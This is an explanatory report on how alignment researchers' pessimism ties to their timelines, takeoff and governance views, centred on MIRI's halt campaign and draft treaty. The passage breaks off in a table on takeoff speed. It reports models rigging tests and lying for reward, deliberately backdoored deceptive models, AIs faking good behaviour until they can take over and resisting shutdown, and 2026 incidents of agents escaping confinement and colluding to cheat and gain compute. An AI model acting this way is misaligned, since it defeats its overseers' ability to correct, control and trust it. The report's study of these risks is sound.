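# How alignment researchers' technical pessimism relates to their views on governance, timelines and takeoff

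## The questions on which alignment researchers differ

Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many of them think that failing to do this with a sufficiently capable system could cause human extinction. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, when such a system will arrive, how quickly AI will go from human-level ability to far beyond it, and what governments should do in the meantime. A researcher's answer to one of these questions can affect their answers to the others.

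Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The company wants working programs, but the model may learn to rig the tests, which would be a small example of misalignment. Paul Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods have this effect. He says that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that when trainers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters will score highly, and he now leads the Alignment Research Center.

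Researchers often split the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means picking the right goal, and the company above failed at it by rewarding passed tests when it wanted working software. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, explains inner failure by comparison with evolution in its 2025 essay *The Problem*. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

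In this report, technical pessimism is the belief that alignment research, given its present state and pace, will probably not make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. This belief is about research, so a technical pessimist can still expect humanity to survive, for instance because governments intervene.

### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and takeoff

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can do, but forecasters define it differently. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. According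 to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed testing a system by training it only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could meet Alexander's definition years before it passed that test.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. AI already has this kind of lead in some narrow fields. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any person. A superintelligence would also have such a lead in physics, military planning and persuasion.

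A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so quoting only "2034" would hide how widely his estimate is spread. Timelines also depend on which event is being forecast, and the choice can move a date by years. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several candidates, among them a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. Comparing forecasts with Erdil on a 2025 podcast, when both were researchers at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett put the capabilities sufficient for 30% yearly economic growth 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less. His median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly longer, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that the capabilities would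 produce it.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Those dates are poor predictions of what will happen if governments intervene, and researchers disagree about whether governments should.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the short end of current forecasts. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November revision, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is at the long end, with a median forecast of 2050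 in spring 2026. That forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, where AGI means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional across non-physical occupations.

In late 2026, "short" timelines put AGI within about five years and "long" ones put it two decades or more away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found none especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it most and that AI experts had underestimated it too. This is some evidence against long timelines, though 18 months of fast progress cannot settle what happens by 2050. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but worries that some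 people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the time from AGI, as he defines it, to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four and a 75% chance of less than ten. The main reason to expect a short gap is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Nobody knows how strong this loop will be. Alexander thinks it could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model.

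Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, since AGI could arrive in 2060 and become superintelligence within a month, or arrive in 2028 and take a decade to do so.

### Governance and P(doom)

Governance covers the laws, international agreements and company rules that shape AI development. Proposals range from transparency requirements to agreed slowdowns to a halt, which is an enforced stop to developing more capable AI. Several depend on compute governance, which controls AI by tracking and limiting the chips and computation that developers need. Under MIRI's proposed "off switch", for example, governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut it down if they chose. A person can favour building the switch while doubting that governments should use it.

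P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure means little without its conditions. In November 2026 Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In his lectures that month, he called takeover something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The summary of his interview by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year on the current trajectory, which is an estimate about timelines rather than a P(doom). The three figures are compatible, but a headline could present any of them as his P(doom).

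The definition of doom matters just as much. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values that controls the AI. His P(doom) is about 20% if only the first outcome counts and 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) if both do. He also says that the 20% would be 50% if companies did no more for safety than ordinary commercial incentives encourage. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond soon with aggressive policy. A P(doom) therefore combines a judgement about the technical problem with a judgement about how companies and governments will behave, so two people who agree about the technical problem can give very different figures.

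### Two meanings of "scaling will not suffice"

People who say that scaling will not be enough may mean that larger and better trained versions of today's models will not reach superintelligence, or that the methods which make today's models behave well will not work on a superintelligence. The two claims are easy to confuse because both can be described as claims about scaling. When OpenAI announced a new alignment team in July 2023, it wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", a passage MIRI quotes. OpenAI was talking about RLHF and similar methods, which rely on people to supervise the AI, and people cannot reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. This does not imply that the models themselves will stop improving.

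Lifland and colleagues deny carry-over without denying capability scaling. Extrapolating from the progress of current systems, they expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also write that companies are "not on track" to align such a system. (Their forecast relies partly on AI systems speeding up research, so it is more than a bet on size.)

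Doubts like those of Hassabis can lead to the reverse combination. Tom's Guide reports that he regards continuous learning, better memory and more dependable reasoning as problems still to solve before AGI. These problems concern ability, so agreeing with him doesn't commit anyone to a view about alignment. Someone could conclude that bigger versions of present models will fall short and still think RLHF will work on whatever comes next, reasoning that giving a model a better memory need not change how trainers reward it.

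People who doubt capability scaling also differ on timelines. Hassabis expects researchers to supply the missing pieces within two or three years. In his 2025 conversation with Barnett, Ege Erdil said AI had made vast progress in mathematics but much less in carrying out plans and adapting them when circumstances change. He expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years.

The truth of either claim affects how likely the other is. If superintelligence requires a new paradigm, meaning a basically different way of building AI, then methods that researchers developed on language models may not work on it. The methods could therefore fail to carry over either because human judges can't keep up with the AI or because the AI they are judging is built differently, and these two problems would need different remedies.

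### Time left against time needed

A simple argument ties these questions together. If somebody builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, catastrophe is likely. Let *T* be the number of years until superintelligence at the present pace, *N* the number of years alignment research still needs, and *D* the delay that governments or companies manage to impose. The dangerous case is

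*T* + *D* < *N*.

Timelines are beliefs about *T*, technical pessimism concerns *N* relative to *T*, and a halt is an attempt to make *D* large. All three quantities are uncertain, so each person holds a probability that the inequality is true. The deadline is also not precisely defined. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, places it at a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this comes less than three years after AGI and a 50% chance that it comes within ten.

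The speed of takeoff affects how many chances developers get to correct their errors. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying something, failing without doing too much harm, and fixing it. A slow takeoff might let them do this over several generations of AI, each a little more capable than the last, while a fast one might go straight from a system too weak to be dangerous to one too strong to correct. MIRI doubts that even the intermediate generations would help enough. It argues that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, and that good behaviour from an AI with no real option to take over is little evidence of how one with that option would behave. Alexander puts even odds on a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning a disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 scared them about terrorism. A warning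 shot could raise *D* as well as teach researchers something.

*N* may also shrink as AI improves. Alexander suggests that the least intelligent AI able to solve alignment might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since companies could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work. If that AI comes before the point of no return, it could finish the research in time. He sees two ways this could fail. Alignment may be harder to train for than the skills that make AI dangerous, because so much of it is philosophical, or a misaligned AI may only pretend to work on the problem. Patel reports a similar hope from Christiano, who thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. MIRI considers it unsound to plan on aligning a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs. Much of the disagreement about *N* is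 over whether this help would be trustworthy when it was needed.

As for *D*, Alexander gives only a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. A well-designed pause here means one that satisfies both countries and most of the AI safety community.

The seven cases below test a naive expectation, which assumes that researchers roughly agree on *N*. If they do, those who expect superintelligence soon should be the pessimists, because little time is left. They should be more pessimistic still if they expect a fast takeoff, which removes the chances for correction. With little hope of raising *T* or lowering *N*, they should want governments to supply a large *D*, and a halt supplies the most. People with long timelines should be relaxed, since they think research has time to finish and a halt would have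 large downsides and little benefit.

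## MIRI: from alignment research to a call for an international halt

Of the seven cases, MIRI comes closest to the naive expectation. It thinks that alignment research is nowhere near ready, that superintelligence may arrive within years and that governments should halt its development. But it came to these views at different times. It spent about two decades on alignment, judged in 2020 that its main research effort had failed, and made an international halt its top priority only in 2023. Technical pessimism alone is therefore not enough to make someone campaign for a halt, since MIRI took three more years to start.

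### Two decades of research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's history, the original goal was to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption after examining it, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what people now call alignment.

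Between 2006 and 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building a community of people who might work on such risks, partly through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the blog LessWrong, which grew out of them. In 2013 it took its present name and focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. A typical question is how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

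Concern about timelines first changed MIRI's plans in 2017, when the amount of money going into AI and the pace of the field made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon. They added a second research programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI and is now its president, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

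MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans and writing up its view of the situation. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". In this view, researchers understood far less than they needed to, and most were working on side questions or assuming the central difficulties away.

How much weight the failure deserves is debatable. The people who reported it had good reason to want their programme to succeed, so their verdict on the programme is credible, but it is weaker evidence about alignment in general. Some researchers point out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever worked on the central problem with original ideas, and that many of them had similar backgrounds. They compare the field to nineteenth-century physics, in which researchers spent decades searching for the ether, the medium through which they believed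 light travelled, until Einstein showed that they did not need one. A field with the wrong concepts can seem stuck just before it makes progress. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before any particular deadline, so it does not help to estimate *N*, the time that alignment research still needs.

### Why MIRI changed its strategy in 2023

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, explained the change in a strategy update in early 2024. He wrote that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and MIRI now thought it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

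MIRI had meanwhile become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) records that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking attendees for their P(doom).

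Until these events, MIRI had considered an international agreement so hard to obtain that it had "much more hope" in some technical route, although the technical work was going badly. Believing that alignment research would not finish in time was therefore not enough to make MIRI campaign for a halt. MIRI also had to come to believe that governments might supply some of the delay, *D*. That belief was still weak. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

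Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, recorded her disagreement in the update. She accepted a short campaign for regulation but thought MIRI's strength over the longer term was research. She wanted more work on empirical research and safety standards, aimed at regulators, government scientists and decision makers in the AI companies. She doubted that public argument would win substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI instead started a programme in technical AI governance in 2024 and parted with its agent foundations team (MIRI 2024). One supporter of that team's research at first thought the split a serious mistake, then decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than staying at an organisation with little hope for their work.

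### The technical argument

Yudkowsky set out the case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). MIRI restated it in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it up for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

MIRI starts by arguing that companies want AI that can complete long, difficult projects, and that such an AI must notice obstacles, find ways round them and keep going. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, and it doesn't require feelings or humanlike desires. Stockfish, the leading chess program, already behaves this way in chess, where it adapts its tactics to its opponent's moves and always plays to win. A system that did the same in every field would be valuable if it had the right goal, but very dangerous otherwise.

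MIRI next claims that training does not give the system the intended goal. Engineers train a modern AI by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals into it, and they cannot read those goals off the numbers afterwards. Training therefore selects for behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares the result to a tiger trained not to eat people. The tiger has learned to associate certain actions with certain consequences, but it still does not care whether its trainer lives.

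Some evidence supports part of this claim. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still word requests so that a model produces output its developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite developers' best efforts to stop them. These failures are good evidence that current training does not give developers reliable control. They are weaker evidence that a model has a stable goal of its own, which the rest of the argument requires, because a model can cheat on a programming test without having a goal that lasts beyond the test.

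MIRI then argues that good behaviour in weak systems doesn't guarantee good behaviour in strong ones. Yudkowsky's 2022 list treats this as a problem of generalisation, because developers can train an AI only in conditions where its failures are survivable but need the results to hold in conditions where a failure would kill everyone. A sufficiently intelligent AI would realise that a test gave it no real chance to seize power, and would behave well until it had one. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being observed. Training can also hide the problem, because developers who reject every version of a model that shows dangerous reasoning may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning they cannot see.

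MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret in later evaluations, clumsily calculating when lying would help it get released. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to hide this behaviour, the experiment is evidence about how hard deception is to detect and remove once it exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce deception.

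The last step in MIRI's argument is that the first failure with a superintelligence is final. An AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. A capable AI with a wrong goal would therefore resist shutdown and correction, and correction is how engineers normally recover from a mistake. MIRI also thinks such an AI would win the conflict. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, completing nearly two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to plan so carefully that they need few tests. It concludes that developers would have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try", without practising on a system that posed the same danger.

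New evidence could change the argument's outcome in two places. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers could inspect a system's goals directly, they would no longer have to infer them from behaviour. MIRI quotes specialists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that the field was far from this. It also doubts that better tools would be enough because, it argues, no separate part of the system is responsible for danger. The persistence and planning that let an AI finish a hard project would also let it seize power.

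The pace of development also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, replying to MIRI, objected that its conclusion leans on a very fast takeoff. If people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before those AIs were obviously superintelligent, the commenter wrote, it would be much more complicated to say whether a takeover was likely. This seems to be a good reason for less confidence, since three years would give researchers more failures to learn from and more capable assistants. It would not remove the problem, because even in a slow takeoff there is a first time when an AI could take over, and nobody will have seen how it behaves in that position. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff. A reader who doesn't should probably still accept the argument, but be less confident in its conclusion than MIRI, whose confidence is over 90%.

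### Why the conclusion does not depend on a date

MIRI's timelines are fairly short and quite uncertain. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median forecast was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher said 52.

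The researcher who said 52 could accept every step of the technical argument. It concludes that people will lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it with methods and understanding like today's, but it does not include a date for when that would happen. The *Malo Bourgon Statement*, which MIRI's chief executive gave to the Senate forum in December 2023, describes alignment as solvable in principle by a large and "plausibly multi-generational" research effort.

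Suppose this means that *N*, the time alignment research needs, is 60 years. Superintelligence would then come too early whether *T*, the time until superintelligence at the present pace, was 5 years or 20, so a 15-year error in the forecast would not change MIRI's recommendation. A forecast of 80 years would change it, because research could then finish without a halt. The conclusion therefore does not depend on any particular date within the range MIRI takes seriously, but it does assume that superintelligence will arrive before alignment research is finished.

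Timelines matter more for how urgent the problem is and for what MIRI does about it. Shorter timelines led it to try new research in 2017 and were one of its reasons for giving research a lower priority in 2023. They also affect what Soares says about his own life. In an October 2026 Mint article, *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he gives a greater than 50% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years, and he has paid nothing into his pension for a decade. His estimate is lower than the 90% or more that MIRI's research leadership gives, but theirs has no deadline and assumes that governments take no aggressive action soon, while his allows for the possibility that they act. He told his interviewer that he did not think extinction was inevitable.

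### What a halt is meant to buy

A halt is useful only if people can do something with the time, most obviously alignment research. MIRI doubts that money alone would make such a research programme work, because few people are competent to judge which proposals to trust. Those few would have to identify one another among many researchers with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas, and they would need the authority to reject every proposal if all of them were bad.

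Yudkowsky and Soares go further. According to a footnote in the strategy update, they think humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They want people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter humans that produces. Yudkowsky has written that he no longer expects civilisation as it stands to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because he thinks its institutions cannot tell real alignment research from worthless research.

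Soares's reasons are somewhat different. He thinks the alignment problem is technically about as hard as mastering other scientific fields has been, and has called it "flatly false" that he considers it extraordinarily hard in purely technical terms. He worries that almost nobody is working on the difficult parts and that researchers will have little time to study generally intelligent machines before those machines can kill them. He also sees a practical advantage in enhancing people, because the risks are far lower and it is much clearer what would count as success, whereas regulators would struggle to recognise when building superintelligence had become safe.

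On Yudkowsky's view, then, a halt that gave today's researchers another 40 years would probably not be enough. It would mainly allow time for enhancement, after which people might be able to reach *N*. Neither man wants a permanent halt. The strategy update describes a future in which humanity never builds superintelligence as an "enormous tragedy".

MIRI as a whole has not adopted the two men's view on enhancement, and the strategy update notes that its staff have different levels of hope in technical research. In the main text of the treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research is a strong field with years of successes and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They do not mention enhancement among these conditions. If Yudkowsky is right that institutions cannot tell good alignment research from bad, this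 test is dangerous because a mistaken consensus would satisfy it.

Scher and colleagues are also less dismissive than *The Problem* of using AI to do the alignment research. They accept that the plan "might work" if companies had a detailed version of it and were far more cautious than they are now. But they still call it an irresponsible gamble, because the first AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous if they are misaligned. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. Since nobody knows how long alignment will take, they would design the agreement to last for decades and let governments end it early.

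### The draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published a conference version in 2026. Scher had presented the idea a few months before the draft, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025). *What Would it Take* used historical arms-control agreements as models and acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work.

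The draft puts the United States and China in charge, through an executive council that could later admit other powers. They would lead a coalition aiming to include every country, because a partial halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These rough estimates of *D* for two weaker policies are much shorter than the decades that MIRI thinks alignment may need.

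The central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. People could keep using existing models. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount by the time a treaty takes effect.

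To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one, so the owner of a permitted private cluster could exceed the lower limit but would find it hard to exceed the upper one.

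Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would start by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. The coalition would later try to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would reduce inspections and let owners use the chips more freely.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would keep improving AI even if governments limited computation. The ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The authors think governments could enforce it by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would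 begin with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, it could use other means to disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

Better algorithms are the main threat to all of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. If a model takes *C* operations to train today, then after *t* years a developer could match it with

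*C* / 3ᵗ

operations. At this rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, which would put it below the level at which inspectors watch at all. Eventually people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and the authors think that governments perhaps could not monitor those and should not want to. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7 on its own, which is nearly two years of average progress.

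The rate may be higher than that. In a December 2025 post, MIRI's governance team suggested that the computation needed to match an existing ability may fall by a factor of 60 a year, in which case the same hundredfold drop would take less than fourteen months. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and the research ban is meant to stop this decline, so neither figure is a forecast of what would happen under the treaty. But if the higher figure is even roughly correct, limits on computation would soon mean little without the research ban. That ban is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a new algorithm may begin as an idea in one person's head, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

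The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. Developers have begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer questions, and training limits do not restrict this. A new paradigm might need much less computation from the start. A member country could run a secret project. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly left the treaty might also build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and their factories would add perhaps a decade of warning, but the authors chose to keep them so that people could keep using safe AI. They accept that the treaty would cost industry money, give up some benefits of AI and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would be a greater threat to freedom.

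If the treaty weakened, a leader who suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to weigh the danger that the project would succeed against the danger of abandoning the treaty and joining the race. The pressure to leave could end the halt before alignment research was ready, and it would grow as algorithms improved.

Unlike MIRI's other writing, its case for the treaty does not require governments to accept that extinction is more than 90% likely. MIRI argues that a 10% chance would be enough, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries insist on precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Someone fairly optimistic about alignment could therefore support the halt, but would still have to believe that researchers would use the extra time well and that the halt would not create comparable dangers of its own.

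### The campaign in 2026

MIRI has spent 2026 promoting the treaty and working on its technical gaps. A summary it published in May (MIRI, 2026) opens with the book's thesis that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. Its governance team has studied how to catch developers who spread an illegal training run across many sites, how to verify that chips are not being used for training by limiting the connections between them, and how longer computation at the time of use affects the training limits. Most of this work addresses weaknesses that the treaty's drafters had admitted.

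*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews the year since the book came out. It reports that Anthropic had discovered by March that its model Mythos could hack as well as a nation state. It also reports that, starting in May, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their confinement and reached the internet, that agents hacked other companies in July, and that groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and obtain computing resources.

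These incidents support the middle of MIRI's argument. Companies trying to build obedient systems built some that broke out and cooperated against their instructions, and OpenAI took weeks to disclose what had happened. The incidents do not test the final step, because people regained control. An optimist could even count them as examples of successful iteration, since the developers survived the failure and can now try to fix the fault. MIRI would answer that this works only until an AI is strong enough to stop developers from fixing it.

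In the week before the anniversary, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, issued a public warning. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged readers of the news site Zeteo to act on such warnings immediately. By late November MIRI had published a response, *Meeting the moment*, which cites Coxon's resignation and the calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and more than a thousand employees. It had also issued a statement, endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, in which Scher observes that the danger has only recently become known in the policy world.

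Since the treaty depends on China, MIRI also keeps a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures, which it updated in October. According to the memo, China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. That is some reason to think talks are possible, but being willing to engage is much less than agreeing to a halt. When Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal, they judged that neither China nor the United States was worried enough to accept a halt.

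### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, raised a problem with this campaign soon after MIRI announced its change of strategy. He was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that civilisation cannot tell real alignment research from worthless research. If so, Dai argued, policymakers cannot tell that Yudkowsky is right either, and it is risky to rest the case for a halt on the claim that alignment is hard. If alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, MIRI and its allies would lose credibility, whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people could not see through. They might lose so much that nobody would listen when they turned to other reasons for a halt.

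Dai also wants a halt. He put the chance of catastrophe, meaning any outcome in which humanity loses most of its potential, at about 50% from failed alignment and about 50% even if alignment succeeds. That makes about 75% in total (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), a third of which comes from cases where alignment succeeds. In those cases, people might use an obedient superintelligence to impose their ideology on everyone, or make terrible moral mistakes with it. As early as 2011, Dai argued that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. He thought then that MIRI was too confident it could solve alignment itself, and he now suspects it is too confident that the problem is out of reach.

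A member of MIRI's staff replied that the organisation says what it believes, and that people should trust it less if its predictions turn out wrong. MIRI would rather argue directly against illusory progress than change the subject, and it should admit that any real progress weakens the case for a halt. The staff member also thought policymakers could check for themselves that alignment is unsolved, that researchers disagree on how to solve it and that many leading scientists see a serious chance of failure, without having to judge the stronger claim that a solution is generations away. Stressing human misuse could also do harm, because a government that believes people can control superintelligence has a reason to race to build it first.

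The reply defends MIRI's honesty well but leaves Dai's practical problem mostly unsolved. MIRI's own argument implies that a model would behave well whether alignment had succeeded or the model was waiting for a chance to take over. Good behaviour therefore cannot change MIRI's mind very much, and an outsider may suspect that nothing could. MIRI could reduce that suspicion by stating in advance which results would change its mind. *The Problem* suggests one candidate, a theory that reliably predicts from an AI's behaviour in training how it will behave once it has real power. MIRI adds, however, that people could fully test such a theory only once, on a superintelligence that was able to take over.

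MIRI has since moved some way towards Dai's advice. Scher and colleagues write that people may support a halt without worrying about misalignment, and they list mass unemployment, war, misuse and concentrated power among the risks a halt would reduce.

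## Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff

MIRI's argument is strongest if AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable quickly, because developers then get little chance to practise. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that the change will be this fast. That year he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would change the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano argued that the change would be gradual in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point, and the two then argued for about two hours in an online chat, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

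Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expects takeoff to be slow in the everyday sense. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable, and might take months. He gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Alexander's account of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. They disagree mainly about what the world will look like just before anyone builds superintelligence.

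### Christiano's test

Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. In the three invented paths below, output first doubles within a single year in year 5.

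| Path | Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after year 4 (start = 100) | Growth in year 5 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10%, 15%, 25%, 50% | 237 | 100% | Slow |
| Small AI sector quadruples yearly | 4%, 6%, 14%, 42% | 179 | 113% | Fast |
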